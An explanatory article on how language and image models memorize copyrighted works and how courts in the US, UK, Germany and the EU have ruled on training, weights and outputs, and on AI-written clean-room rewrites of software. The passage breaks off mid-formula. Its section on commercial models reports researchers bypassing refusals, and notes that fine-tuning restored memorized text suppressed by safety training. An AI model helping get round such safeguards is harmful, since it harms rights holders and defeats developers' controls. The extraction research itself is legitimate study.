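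The formula for repeated attempts can also overstate how hard extraction is, because it assumes that the user samples at random and wants an exact copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found substantially more memorization when it counted near-exact copies.

### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the weights private and add safeguards against copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a known technique for getting around refusals.

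The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
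| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row describes one run with settings chosen for that model, so the table isn't a fair ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so it may have memorized more than it produced. Most of the 11 copyrighted books yielded far less than Harry Potter, typically under 10%. A novel published in July 2025, which the models could not have memorized, yielded nothing. These models are now well over a year old, and the results don't show how easily anyone could extract a book from their successors.

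Image generators can memorize pictures too. Many learn by removing noise added to training pictures, so reproducing the original picture gives the lowest loss. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion using the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data. They generated 500 images for each caption and found about 100 near-copies of training pictures, a far lower rate than for popular novels in Llama 3.1 70B. Partial copying may be easier. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) note that Getty Images got its trademark to appear in Stable Diffusion's output, but used prompts that imitated the wording of its own captions.

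### What the safeguards leave behind

An output filter checks the model's text before the user receives it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter detects a book, the user gets an empty response and a notice identifying the source. Filtering doesn't change the weights, and people who download an open-weight model can run it without a filter. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that Google's filter implies a further set of copies, because Google must have something to compare the output with. However, Google could be using digital fingerprints from which nobody could read a book, rather than the books themselves.

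Developers also train chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages. This training changes the weights, but the text can remain in them. Liu and colleagues found that the basic version of Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce up to 2,680 words in a row, while the chatbot version reproduced little. They then fine-tuned the chatbot version, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case from Haruki Murakami's novels. Much of the text came back, and it came from books by other writers.

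Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, in an experiment with 81 books by 47 authors. They then gave the models summaries of books they had left out of the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest passage any of the models reproduced was about 460 words. The researchers also reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

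The 85–90% figure is much weaker evidence than the long passages. It counts every run of five or more words that appears both in the book and in any of the 100 outputs generated for each excerpt. Together, the outputs for a book were about 100 times its length. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objected that five-word matches can be coincidences, and that a capable model can reassemble a sentence from the names, events and phrases that the summaries supply. Cooper, who is also an author of most of the other extraction studies described here, accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text.

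The breakdown by length in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* largely supports this objection. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the models reproduced 48.5% of the average book by the five-word measure. Only 5.6% of the matching text was in runs of 50 words or more, or about 3% of a book. Comparing the outputs for one book with an unrelated book gave a score of 11.1%, so chance explains only part of the matches. But this check can't measure how much of the text the summaries revealed, since they described a different book from the one used for comparison. Testing books published after the models' training would have addressed both chance matches and the influence of the summaries.

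Some books were exceptions to the low average. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more. In tests on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, brought out long passages about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's did, while machine-written stories brought out far fewer. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on ordinary literature may therefore weaken its own safeguards.

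Developers can also act during training, by removing duplicates, which reduces memorization without ruling it out, or by leaving a work out altogether. Even if they leave it out, the model may learn passages that other sources quote. Microsoft didn't train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete famous quotations that appear in one of the Books3 titles.

Near access-freeness, which Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed in 2023, sets a mathematical limit on copying. It compares a model with a "safe" model trained without access to the work in question. In its strictest form, it requires that for every protected work $C$, prompt $x$ and output $y$,

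$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

With $k = 10$, the model can be at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce any given passage. If the safe model gives a passage a probability of $10^{-21}$, the model's limit is about $10^{-18}$, so in practice nobody will ever get the passage.

A developer can meet such a limit by splitting the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and training a model on each half. The system then gives each possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. If only one model has memorized a novel, the other model's low probability keeps the system from reproducing it. But the first model's weights may still hold the novel, and anyone who obtained those weights could try to extract it. The split also fails if passages from the novel appear in both halves, which is most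 likely for popular books that many websites quote.

### Do the weights contain the book?

OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from" and consist of large strings of numbers. On this view, the weights hold only statistical patterns, and a user who gets a copy has produced it by prompting. The economist Tyler Cowen defended the view with a joke, which Cooper and Grimmelmann quote. He said the *New York Times* should sue the toothpick company, because you can read today's paper from a toothpick if you measure it in exactly the right way and translate the result into English.

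Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model that has memorized an article differs from a toothpick because training has made it much more likely to produce that article than other text. The prompt doesn't put the article in the model. Being numbers doesn't prevent the weights from containing the article, since a digital music file also consists of numbers.

A simple test of whether the weights store a work is how much of the text the user had to supply. Instructions for reading an article from a toothpick would have to contain as much information as the article itself. But the prompt for the Harry Potter novel was only "Mr. and Mrs. D", and the model produced about 77,000 words. Apart from the chapter numbers, the wording can only have come from the weights. The same model could reproduce less than half a percent of *Sandman Slim*, so describing the weights as general patterns may be nearly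 accurate for that book.

Haviv and colleagues accept that weights encode information about the training data but deny that this makes the weights a copy. They argue that an encrypted PDF has all the information in the original but arguably isn't a copy if nobody has the key. Researchers can reconstruct pictures from scans of a person's brain activity, and that doesn't prove that the brain contains a copy. Extraction also draws on what the researcher already knows, as when someone prompts a model with one passage of *The Great Gatsby* to get the next.

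The comparison with an encrypted file fits the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that would take longer than the age of the universe to produce, but it fits poorly for the Harry Potter novel, which the researchers recovered with about 100 lines of standard code. Many books fall between these two cases, and whether a model contains one of them depends on how much effort and prior knowledge a definition of "copy" allows. Computer scientists can measure that effort but can't decide how much the definition should allow, and the courts in *GEMA v OpenAI* and *Getty v Stability AI* reached different results.

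## Whether trained weights infringe copyright: the court rulings

A developer that trains a model on a novel without permission can infringe the novel's copyright at three points. The developer copies the novel when it downloads the text and trains on it. The finished weights may be a copy if the model has memorized the text. The model may later output passages to users.

The consequences depend on which of these a court finds. The developer can choose the country where copying for training happens, and that copying is over before anyone uses the model. If the weights are a copy, everyone who downloads an open-weight model makes another copy, wherever they live, and a court might order the developer to delete the model. An infringing output concerns only the text that appears, so an output filter may be enough to prevent it.

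News reports often describe all these cases as rulings on "AI training", although few courts have had to decide more than one or two of the three points. Six judgments from June 2025 to September 2026 compare as follows:

| Case | Copying for training | Weights as a copy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (California, June 2025) | Lawful, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Judge assumed that they were, and still found training lawful | Not at issue |
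| *Kadrey v. Meta* (California, June 2025) | Lawful, for lack of evidence of harm | Judge had rejected a related claim in 2023 | Too little to matter |
| *Getty v Stability AI* (London, November 2025) | Claim withdrawn | No infringement | Claim withdrawn |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* (Munich, November 2025) | Not decided | Infringement | Infringement |
| *GEMA v Suno* (Munich, July 2026) | Infringement | Infringement | Infringement |
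| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (Philadelphia, September 2026) | Infringement | Not at issue | Not at issue |

### A model as an imported article

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion, alleging that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures. Getty dropped most of its case before the trial ended, leaving a claim about the model itself. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty gave up its claim about training because it could not connect the training to the United Kingdom, and gave up its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned.

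Importing an article into the UK infringes copyright if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy". Under section 27 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This stops someone from having pirated records pressed abroad and then selling them in the UK. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion is also an infringing copy, because if Stability had trained the model in the UK, it would have infringed copyright by copying Getty's pictures there.

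Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument on November 4, 2025, although she agreed with Getty on several points. She held that a model can be an "article" even though it is intangible, and that Stability had imported the model by making the weights available for download in the UK, as Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes. She also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have had reason to know it, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermark appeared. But in her view an infringing copy must be a copy, so the article must contain the work or have contained it at some time. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images*, quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v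 Getty* (2025) reproduces the passage in which she wrote that the copying during development was "of no relevance".

Her reading avoids an odd result. If any article made with the help of an infringing copy were itself an infringing copy, a kettle designed by an engineer who had photocopied a textbook would be an infringing copy of the textbook, and a shop that knew about the photocopying could not import it. Still, the wording of section 27 supports Getty, because it defines an infringing copy by how the article was made and doesn't say that the article must contain the work. The lawyers Popple and Acton of Taylor Wessing think the point is arguable either way.

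Smith's finding that Stable Diffusion stores none of Getty's pictures is weaker than it looks, because Getty never alleged that it did, so she didn't have to weigh evidence of memorization from both sides. Her finding also covers only the works in the case, and researchers had already extracted near-copies of other training pictures from Stable Diffusion.

### Song lyrics in the parameters

One week after the Getty ruling, on November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court I decided a case mainly about memorization. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT produced the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court compared these outputs with the originals and concluded that the model must have memorized the lyrics, because they were too long and complex to have appeared by chance.

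German law follows a 2001 EU directive that gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The court held that memorized lyrics fall under this right even though they exist only in values spread across the model's parameters. The court found it sufficient that a user could make the lyrics readable again with a prompt.

OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them, unless the owner has reserved the right. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to assemble training data. But it held that storing the lyrics in the model goes beyond analyzing them, so the exception didn't cover the copy in the weights. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs, because the requests were so simple that the wording had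 to come from OpenAI's model.

OpenAI has appealed, so the judgment isn't final. The same Munich court has also applied its view of memorization to music. GEMA sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs from short descriptions, over six compositions. In July 2026 the court found infringement in the training, the model and the outputs, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The judges compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3. These formats discard some of the original data, but an MP3 of a song is still a copy of the song. The court banned Suno from producing outputs that closely imitate the six songs, as The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reported.

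The comparison with an MP3 works well for lyrics that a model produces on request, but less well for texts that it can reproduce only after very many attempts, because a music player recovers every MP3 equally easily. The Munich judges did not have to decide how many attempts would be too many for the comparison to hold, because GEMA had chosen famous songs, whose lyrics the model produced readily.

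### How far the two courts disagree

Much of the difference in outcome between the Suno and Getty rulings comes from what the claimants argued. GEMA brought evidence of memorized lyrics, while Getty conceded that the model stored none of its pictures and argued that this didn't matter. The two courts also describe models differently, and The Freelance says the Suno judgment directly contradicts the Getty ruling.

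The British and German statutes also differ less than the results suggest. British law defines copying to include storing a work in any medium by electronic means, which could describe a memorized song about as well as the German wording does. The important difference is in the claims. GEMA accused OpenAI of reproducing the lyrics, whereas Getty had dropped its equivalent claim and had to argue that the model fell under provisions about imported articles.

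A music publisher might well win a suit in London, without overturning anything Smith decided, if it showed that a downloadable model reproduces a whole song when prompted with the title. On her reasoning, the model could be an article, the download could be an importation, and an article that contains a copy of a work can be an infringing copy. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* adds the condition "unless they store or reproduce copyright works" in the rest of its title.

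More often, probably, a model has trained on a work that nobody can get it to reproduce, such as one photograph among billions. Under the London ruling, the photographer has no claim over the weights. The Munich court's reasoning doesn't help either, since it infers that the weights contain a copy from the fact that the model can output the work. In both places, then, the weights don't infringe copyright in a work the model learned from but can't reproduce. The photographer has to object to the training itself, and whether that objection can succeed depends on where the training happened.

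### Training in another country

Copyright is territorial, so British copyright covers only copying in Britain. Paul, Weiss report that Smith saw evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's works, probably in the United States. Getty couldn't show that any of this training took place in the UK, so the evidence didn't help its case there. On this ruling, a developer can train a model wherever the law is most lenient and then import the weights into Britain to sell, as long as they don't store the works.

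Getty is trying to close this gap on appeal. In December 2025 Smith gave it permission to appeal because the claim had "a real prospect of success" and raised a new point of law that could affect software in general. The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Popple and Acton expected a decision within about two months of the hearing.

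The judges will decide whether an article that has never contained a copy can be an infringing copy. Getty didn't raise at trial whether models store their training data, so the judges won't decide that question. Stability may also ask them to reconsider whether an "article" can be intangible, and it could win on that point, which has nothing to do with training.

A victory for Getty might have limited effect. Popple and Acton point out that Stability distributes the weights in the UK only with the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion. Customers who use a website instead send prompts to servers abroad and get pictures back, so no weights enter the country. Developers could avoid liability by ending downloads, which would penalize open-weight models in particular.

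The Munich court was much bolder about foreign training in the Suno case. It found that German law on collecting societies gave it jurisdiction over copying in the United States, and it applied American law to that copying. The Freelance reports that 30 pages of the judgment explain fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The court also found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get them. A German regional court ruled on fair use for a music generator before any American appeals court had ruled on AI training. Its view of American law won't bind American judges, but it could still cost Suno money in Germany.

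### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American appellate ruling came two months later and concerned a non-generative model. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that took a legal question in ordinary English and returned relevant passages from about ten million American court opinions, which anyone is free to copy.

To train the search engine, Ross needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. It hired LegalEase, whose writers and subcontractor produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. A headnote is a short statement by Westlaw's editors of one legal point in an opinion, with a link to the passage where the judge makes that point. The "great"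 answers were most often the passages that Westlaw had linked to the headnotes.

Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, and sued it in May 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first sent the question of fair use to a jury, then postponed the trial two days before it was due to start. Bibas (2025) revised the decision to send fair use to a jury and ruled for Thomson Reuters, finding that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes. He compared a larger batch of headnotes with the memos and the opinions, and kept those where the memo's question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion's wording, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

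On September 29, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the panel that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

American courts weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. Ross had an intuitive argument about purpose, since it used the headnotes only in training and showed its users only public court opinions. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges allowed that the use in training was arguably slightly different, but looked at what the training was for. They called the use "minimally transformative, at best" because Westlaw uses headnotes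 to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same.

Ross also cited decisions that allowed programmers to copy software when they had to copy it to reach parts that copyright doesn't protect. The court replied that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying." It said Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions and had used headnotes only because they were quicker.

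The nature of the work slightly favored Ross, because headnotes are largely factual. On quantity, Ross said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes (about 22,000, so it must have been counting many more than the 2,243). The court answered that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross didn't need any of them. The effect on the market also counted against Ross, because it had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price and some law firms had switched.

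Training did not excuse the copying here, even though none of the copied material appeared in the output. But the case was easier than most because so much of the copying happened outside the model. LegalEase's writers put the headnotes into memos that anyone could read, so the court could compare the memos with the headnotes directly, as one might compare two pieces of code, without having to work out what the weights contained.

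### What the ruling means for generative AI

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision as a disservice to fair use and argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. There may be few ways to state a point of law accurately, and if Westlaw owns one of them, competitors have less room to state the law correctly. This criticism has some merit, but the 2,243 headnotes are a poor example of the problem. Bibas had chosen them because their wording differed from the judge's, so there were at least two ways to make each point. The appeals court did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would have any protection.

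Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the opposite side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The court stressed that Ross's system wasn't generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nonetheless expect to test the court's reasoning in pending cases almost immediately.

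A chatbot developer's legal risk depends largely on how broadly a court describes a product's purpose. Westlaw and Ross both help people find relevant law. If a court described a newspaper and a chatbot that answers questions about today's news as both informing people about current events, Ross's argument about an intermediate step would fail for the chatbot too. A novel and a coding assistant share no such purpose, even if the assistant's model trained on the novel. The same general-purpose model can answer news questions and write code, so a court would have to decide which of its uses count.

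The court's point about necessity is also harder to apply to a language model. Ross could have used free material instead. A developer can argue that copyright doesn't protect grammar, facts or common knowledge, and that a model can learn how people write today only from recent texts, most of which are under copyright. Publishers answer that the developer can buy a licence. If a licence is available, copying without one looks more like a way to save money, a reason that didn't help Ross.

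### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco had already applied the same four factors to language models in June 2025, and both ruled that training was fair use. The Third Circuit's decision doesn't bind them because California is under a different appeals court.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each way the company had used its copies. Anthropic had bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup held that this was fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy. He also held that copying books to train the model was fair use and highly transformative, because the model learns from them to write something different. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them as a permanent library, whether or not it trained on them, and he held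 that this wasn't fair use.

The authors argued that the finished model retained compressed copies of their books. Alsup assumed this was true and still ruled that the training was fair use. He compared the model to a person who memorizes great books and then writes something new in a blend of their styles. On this reasoning, an American case might not depend on whether the weights are a copy, the question on which the London and Munich courts disagreed, because even a copy may be lawful. An important reason Alsup was not troubled by memorization was that the authors didn't allege that Claude had given any user an infringing passage. He said that the case would be different if they had.

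Anthropic therefore won on training but faced a trial over its library of pirated books. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, and the case covered roughly 480,000 works, so the maximum was about $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. The payment was for acquiring the books from pirate sources, and the settlement didn't change Alsup's ruling that training on books is fair use. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed that ruling.

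*Kadrey v. Meta* was decided two days after *Bartz*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued over Meta's Llama models. In 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their claim that the models were infringing adaptations of their books, calling it "nonsensical". By 2025 he also had evidence that Llama would not output more than about 50 words from any of their books, even when prompted in ways designed to extract the text. Later measurements for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* are consistent with that limit, but it would be far too low for the first Harry Potter novel, whose author wasn't a plaintiff.

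Chhabria ruled for Meta reluctantly. He thought training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if none of them copies a sentence. The authors suing Meta lost because they had presented almost no evidence of this harm, which he called market dilution. Alsup had dismissed the same concern, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works.

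The comparison with schoolchildren seems weak, since a school doesn't produce thousands of books a day. But market dilution is also a difficult theory, because copyright protects authors against copying, and a rival thriller that copies nothing is normally lawful however many readers it takes away. If dilution counts, an author could win damages for sales lost to a model but not for the same loss to human imitators. The best defence of Chhabria's view is that the developer, unlike most human imitators, first made an unauthorized copy, and fair use is an excuse for that copy.

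The judges also disagreed about piracy. Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries too, but Chhabria thought he had to judge the downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training. If that purpose was fair, it could excuse the way Meta got the books, at least for these plaintiffs. He left for later a claim that Meta had also uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them. Alsup required Anthropic to justify its library of pirated books separately from training, and it couldn't. The Third Circuit has yet to face this question, but it said that if good faith still matters in fair use, Ross's attempts to get into Westlaw with other people's credentials counted against the company.

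### When the model produces the work

A claimant who sues over a model's output does not have to prove what the weights contain, as the *Getty* case shows in trade mark law. Stable Diffusion had trained on so many watermarked pictures that it sometimes drew "Getty Images" or "iStock" across new ones, though no one at Stability had written an instruction to do so. Smith held that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks in a limited number of pictures, all from older versions of the model. Training was no defence, because the ruling depended on the mark that appeared on the picture. Popple and Acton report that, despite this win, Getty must pay 69.4% of Stability's legal costs, including almost £4.4 million up front.

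The EU's Court of Justice is considering a case about chatbot output, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which publishes Hungarian news websites, complained about how Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, answered a request about one of its articles, on a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. It said the chatbot's summary reproduced too much of the text. EU law gives press publishers a right over online uses of their articles for two years, but the right doesn't cover single words or "very short extracts". A Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether the chatbot's answer infringes the publisher's rights and whether Google is responsible for an answer produced at a user's request. It also asked whether training a chatbot is reproduction and, if so, whether the exception for text and data mining covers it.

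An Advocate General has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion advises the Court's judges but doesn't bind them, and they usually decide some months later. Their ruling would apply throughout the EU, including in the Munich courts.

The Court could rule against Google over the chatbot's output without deciding what a model stores. A chatbot connected to a search engine can fetch and summarize an article when a user asks about it. The article need not have been in the training data, and Google would be responsible for the answer in much the same way as if it had written a program to copy the article. If the Court also rules on training, it will have to decide whether a developer may copy articles for analysis when the resulting product competes with them.

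## Copying software and models by training on them

Copyright protects the way a programmer wrote a program, but not what the program does. The US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that a program's functionality isn't protected. A competitor may therefore sell software that does the same job, as long as it doesn't copy the original's expression. But someone who translates the original into another programming language, keeping its structure, can infringe even if no line matches.

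### The clean room

Two programmers who independently write the same code do not infringe each other's copyright. But someone who has read the original may reproduce parts of it without noticing. In 1976 an American court found that George Harrison had unconsciously copied an earlier song in "My Sweet Lord".

Companies use a clean room to rule out copying. In 1982 Compaq wanted its own version of the BIOS, the software that starts an IBM personal computer. One team studied IBM's BIOS and wrote a specification of what it did. A second team, which had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new BIOS from the specification. Any similarity then had to come from what a BIOS has to do or from chance. According to *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026), such projects used to take weeks or months, and coding agents can do a version of one in hours.

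Whether a language model can serve as the second team depends first on whether it was trained on the code. If the program is a popular open-source library, it almost certainly was, and telling the model to ignore the original doesn't undo that training. The model probably wasn't trained on source code that the developer never published.

Having seen the original code matters only if some of that code's expression ends up in the new program. A model may have memorized one library nearly word for word and very little of another, as with novels. If the weights are public, investigators can measure how much the model has memorized, which they can't do with an engineer.

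The people involved also have to keep to separate roles. Someone who knows the original can write the specification, as Compaq's first team did. But if that person then corrects the model's code, the original may influence the new program through those corrections.

A developer could use a model as the clean room's second team by training it on data that excludes the library and everything adapted from it, then giving it only the specification. That would be expensive, and copies of the library under other names might remain in the data. A model trained on the original can't provide the assurance that a clean room is meant to give. But the law doesn't require a clean room, and a developer can try to prove in other ways that nobody copied.

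### The chardet rewrite

Dan Blanchard tried this in March 2026. He maintains chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim wrote the library in 2006 and released it under the LGPL, a variant of the GPL that also requires modified versions to keep the same terms. That licence had kept chardet out of Python's standard library.

On March 2 Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which Claude had written under his direction, with the much more permissive MIT licence. The chardet *Changelog* (2026) describes it as a "ground-up" rewrite, 41 times faster than version 6.0.0 and 2.3 percentage points more accurate. Two days later Pilgrim, who had left public internet life in 2011, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He argued that this was not a clean-room rewrite, because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code, and that adding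 "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

Blanchard had worked on chardet for more than a decade, and he agreed that he had not kept the usual separation. But he called the clean room "a means to an end" and said he could show directly that the new code was independent. He had written a design document, started in an empty repository without the old source, and told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or GPL. He then reviewed and tested the results.

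The process also departed from clean-room practice in other ways. Willison pointed out that Claude had very likely trained on chardet. He also found in the published plan that Claude had looked at one file from the old version, a list of character sets and their properties. Copyright probably protects little in such a list, but the second team in a clean-room rewrite isn't supposed to see any of the original.

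Blanchard's case therefore depends on the result. He used JPlag, a plagiarism detector for source code, and found that version 7.0.0 was at most 1.29% similar to the previous release. Comparisons involving other releases gave scores of about 80–93%. The low similarity to the previous release is good evidence that Claude didn't copy large parts of the code line by line.

A low similarity score is weak evidence that the new version of chardet isn't an adaptation. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) gives the example of a translation of chardet into Lisp, which would score very low even though most people would call it derived from the original. Pilgrim wrote chardet itself by porting Mozilla's detector to Python by hand. A similarity checker would probably find little in common between programs in two different languages, yet Blanchard said in 2021 that the older code's licence prevented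 him from changing chardet's.

To show that version 7.0.0 is an adaptation, Pilgrim would have to identify expression that survived from earlier versions, such as a distinctive way of organizing the detection. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, knew of nobody who had identified any. When Beasley (2026) asked the legal mailing list of Fedora, a Linux distribution, how to handle the new version, Fontana replied that he wasn't persuaded it was a copy or derivative work. *You never actually own a project* argues that Pilgrim is right and that using Claude gave Blanchard no right to relicense. On the evidence so far, Fontana's position is stronger. Exposure to the old program makes copying plausible, but copyright doesn't stop someone from writing a new program just because they know the old one.

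No lawsuit appears to have followed. On March 24 Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't require users to keep a copyright notice. *The Chardet Controversy*, on the site of the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, describes this as an attempt to deflect the question of whether anyone owns copyright in AI-written code. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, posting as bkuhn, said he was leading an analysis that would take a long time, and that commercial users should call their lawyers in the meantime. Many users have adopted 7.x without waiting for the analysis. According to pepy.tech's *chardet* page in July 2026, one 7.x release accounted for 39.5% of the previous quarter's downloads, slightly more than the most popular LGPL version.

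### The case for allowing rewrites

Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* argues that AI now lets people relicense any open-source project. If so, the same-terms condition in the GPL and LGPL, known as copyleft, would lose much of its force. Corbet worries about this too.

But free software itself depends on the freedom to reimplement. The GNU project, which created the GPL, began in the 1980s by rewriting Unix so that people could use a system like it without AT&T's permission. Compaq's BIOS helped other manufacturers compete with IBM, and chardet's users got a faster library. If copyright covered function, the company that wrote the first spreadsheet could have kept competitors out for most of a century.

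Copyleft worked partly because complying with a licence was cheaper than rewriting the code. AI reduces that advantage without taking away any of authors' rights. Meeker's site objects that a company that rewrites a library also has to maintain it, which usually costs more than complying. Maintenance costs will deter fewer companies as coding agents take over that work too.

Companies that keep their code secret face the same competition. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas released open-source versions of seven Adobe applications, reportedly made with Claude Opus 5.5. Guadamuz (2026) reports in *Recreating Adobe* that the project describes them as clean-room reimplementations based on public specifications and on observing Adobe's software, though it isn't clear how much of the code Claude wrote. Keeping its source code secret makes Adobe's software harder to copy, but it would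 also make it harder for Adobe than for Pilgrim to argue that the model had seen the original.

### Doe v. GitHub

GitHub's Copilot sometimes reproduced existing code without the notices that the code's licences required. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms, without permission. The trial judge dismissed the section 1202(b) claim and certified the order for an immediate appeal on September 27, 2024, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

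The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal on September 16, 2026. The complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing the plaintiffs' code "essentially verbatim", and the court accepted that the plaintiffs faced a substantial risk of injury. But Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the court that Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices, rather than removing notices from existing copies.

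If a programmer's script copies a function from GitHub and deletes the licence notice, it has removed the notice from a copy, which the section forbids. If a model has memorized the function and outputs it without the notice, the user gets the same lines, but on the court's reading nobody has removed anything. This is a clear case of laundering, regardless of what GitHub intended, because the rule depends on a removal step that the model skips.

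The programmers also had an "input" theory about how the training data was prepared. It may fit the statute better, because at that stage someone has a copy with a notice in it. The court refused to consider this theory because the programmers hadn't properly raised it, so another plaintiff could still try it. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported the defendants, acknowledges that the ruling isn't a defence in every case. Close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

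The court also did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright in the ordinary way, because the only other claims left in the case were two for breach of contract. Contract law may suit the programmers' complaint better, because a typical open-source licence requires any copy of the code to include the notice. Its wording covers both a person who deletes the notice and a model that never writes it.

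### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also copy what another company's model does. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". If $p_T(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_S(y \mid x)$ is the student's, the aim is to minimize

$$\sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}$$

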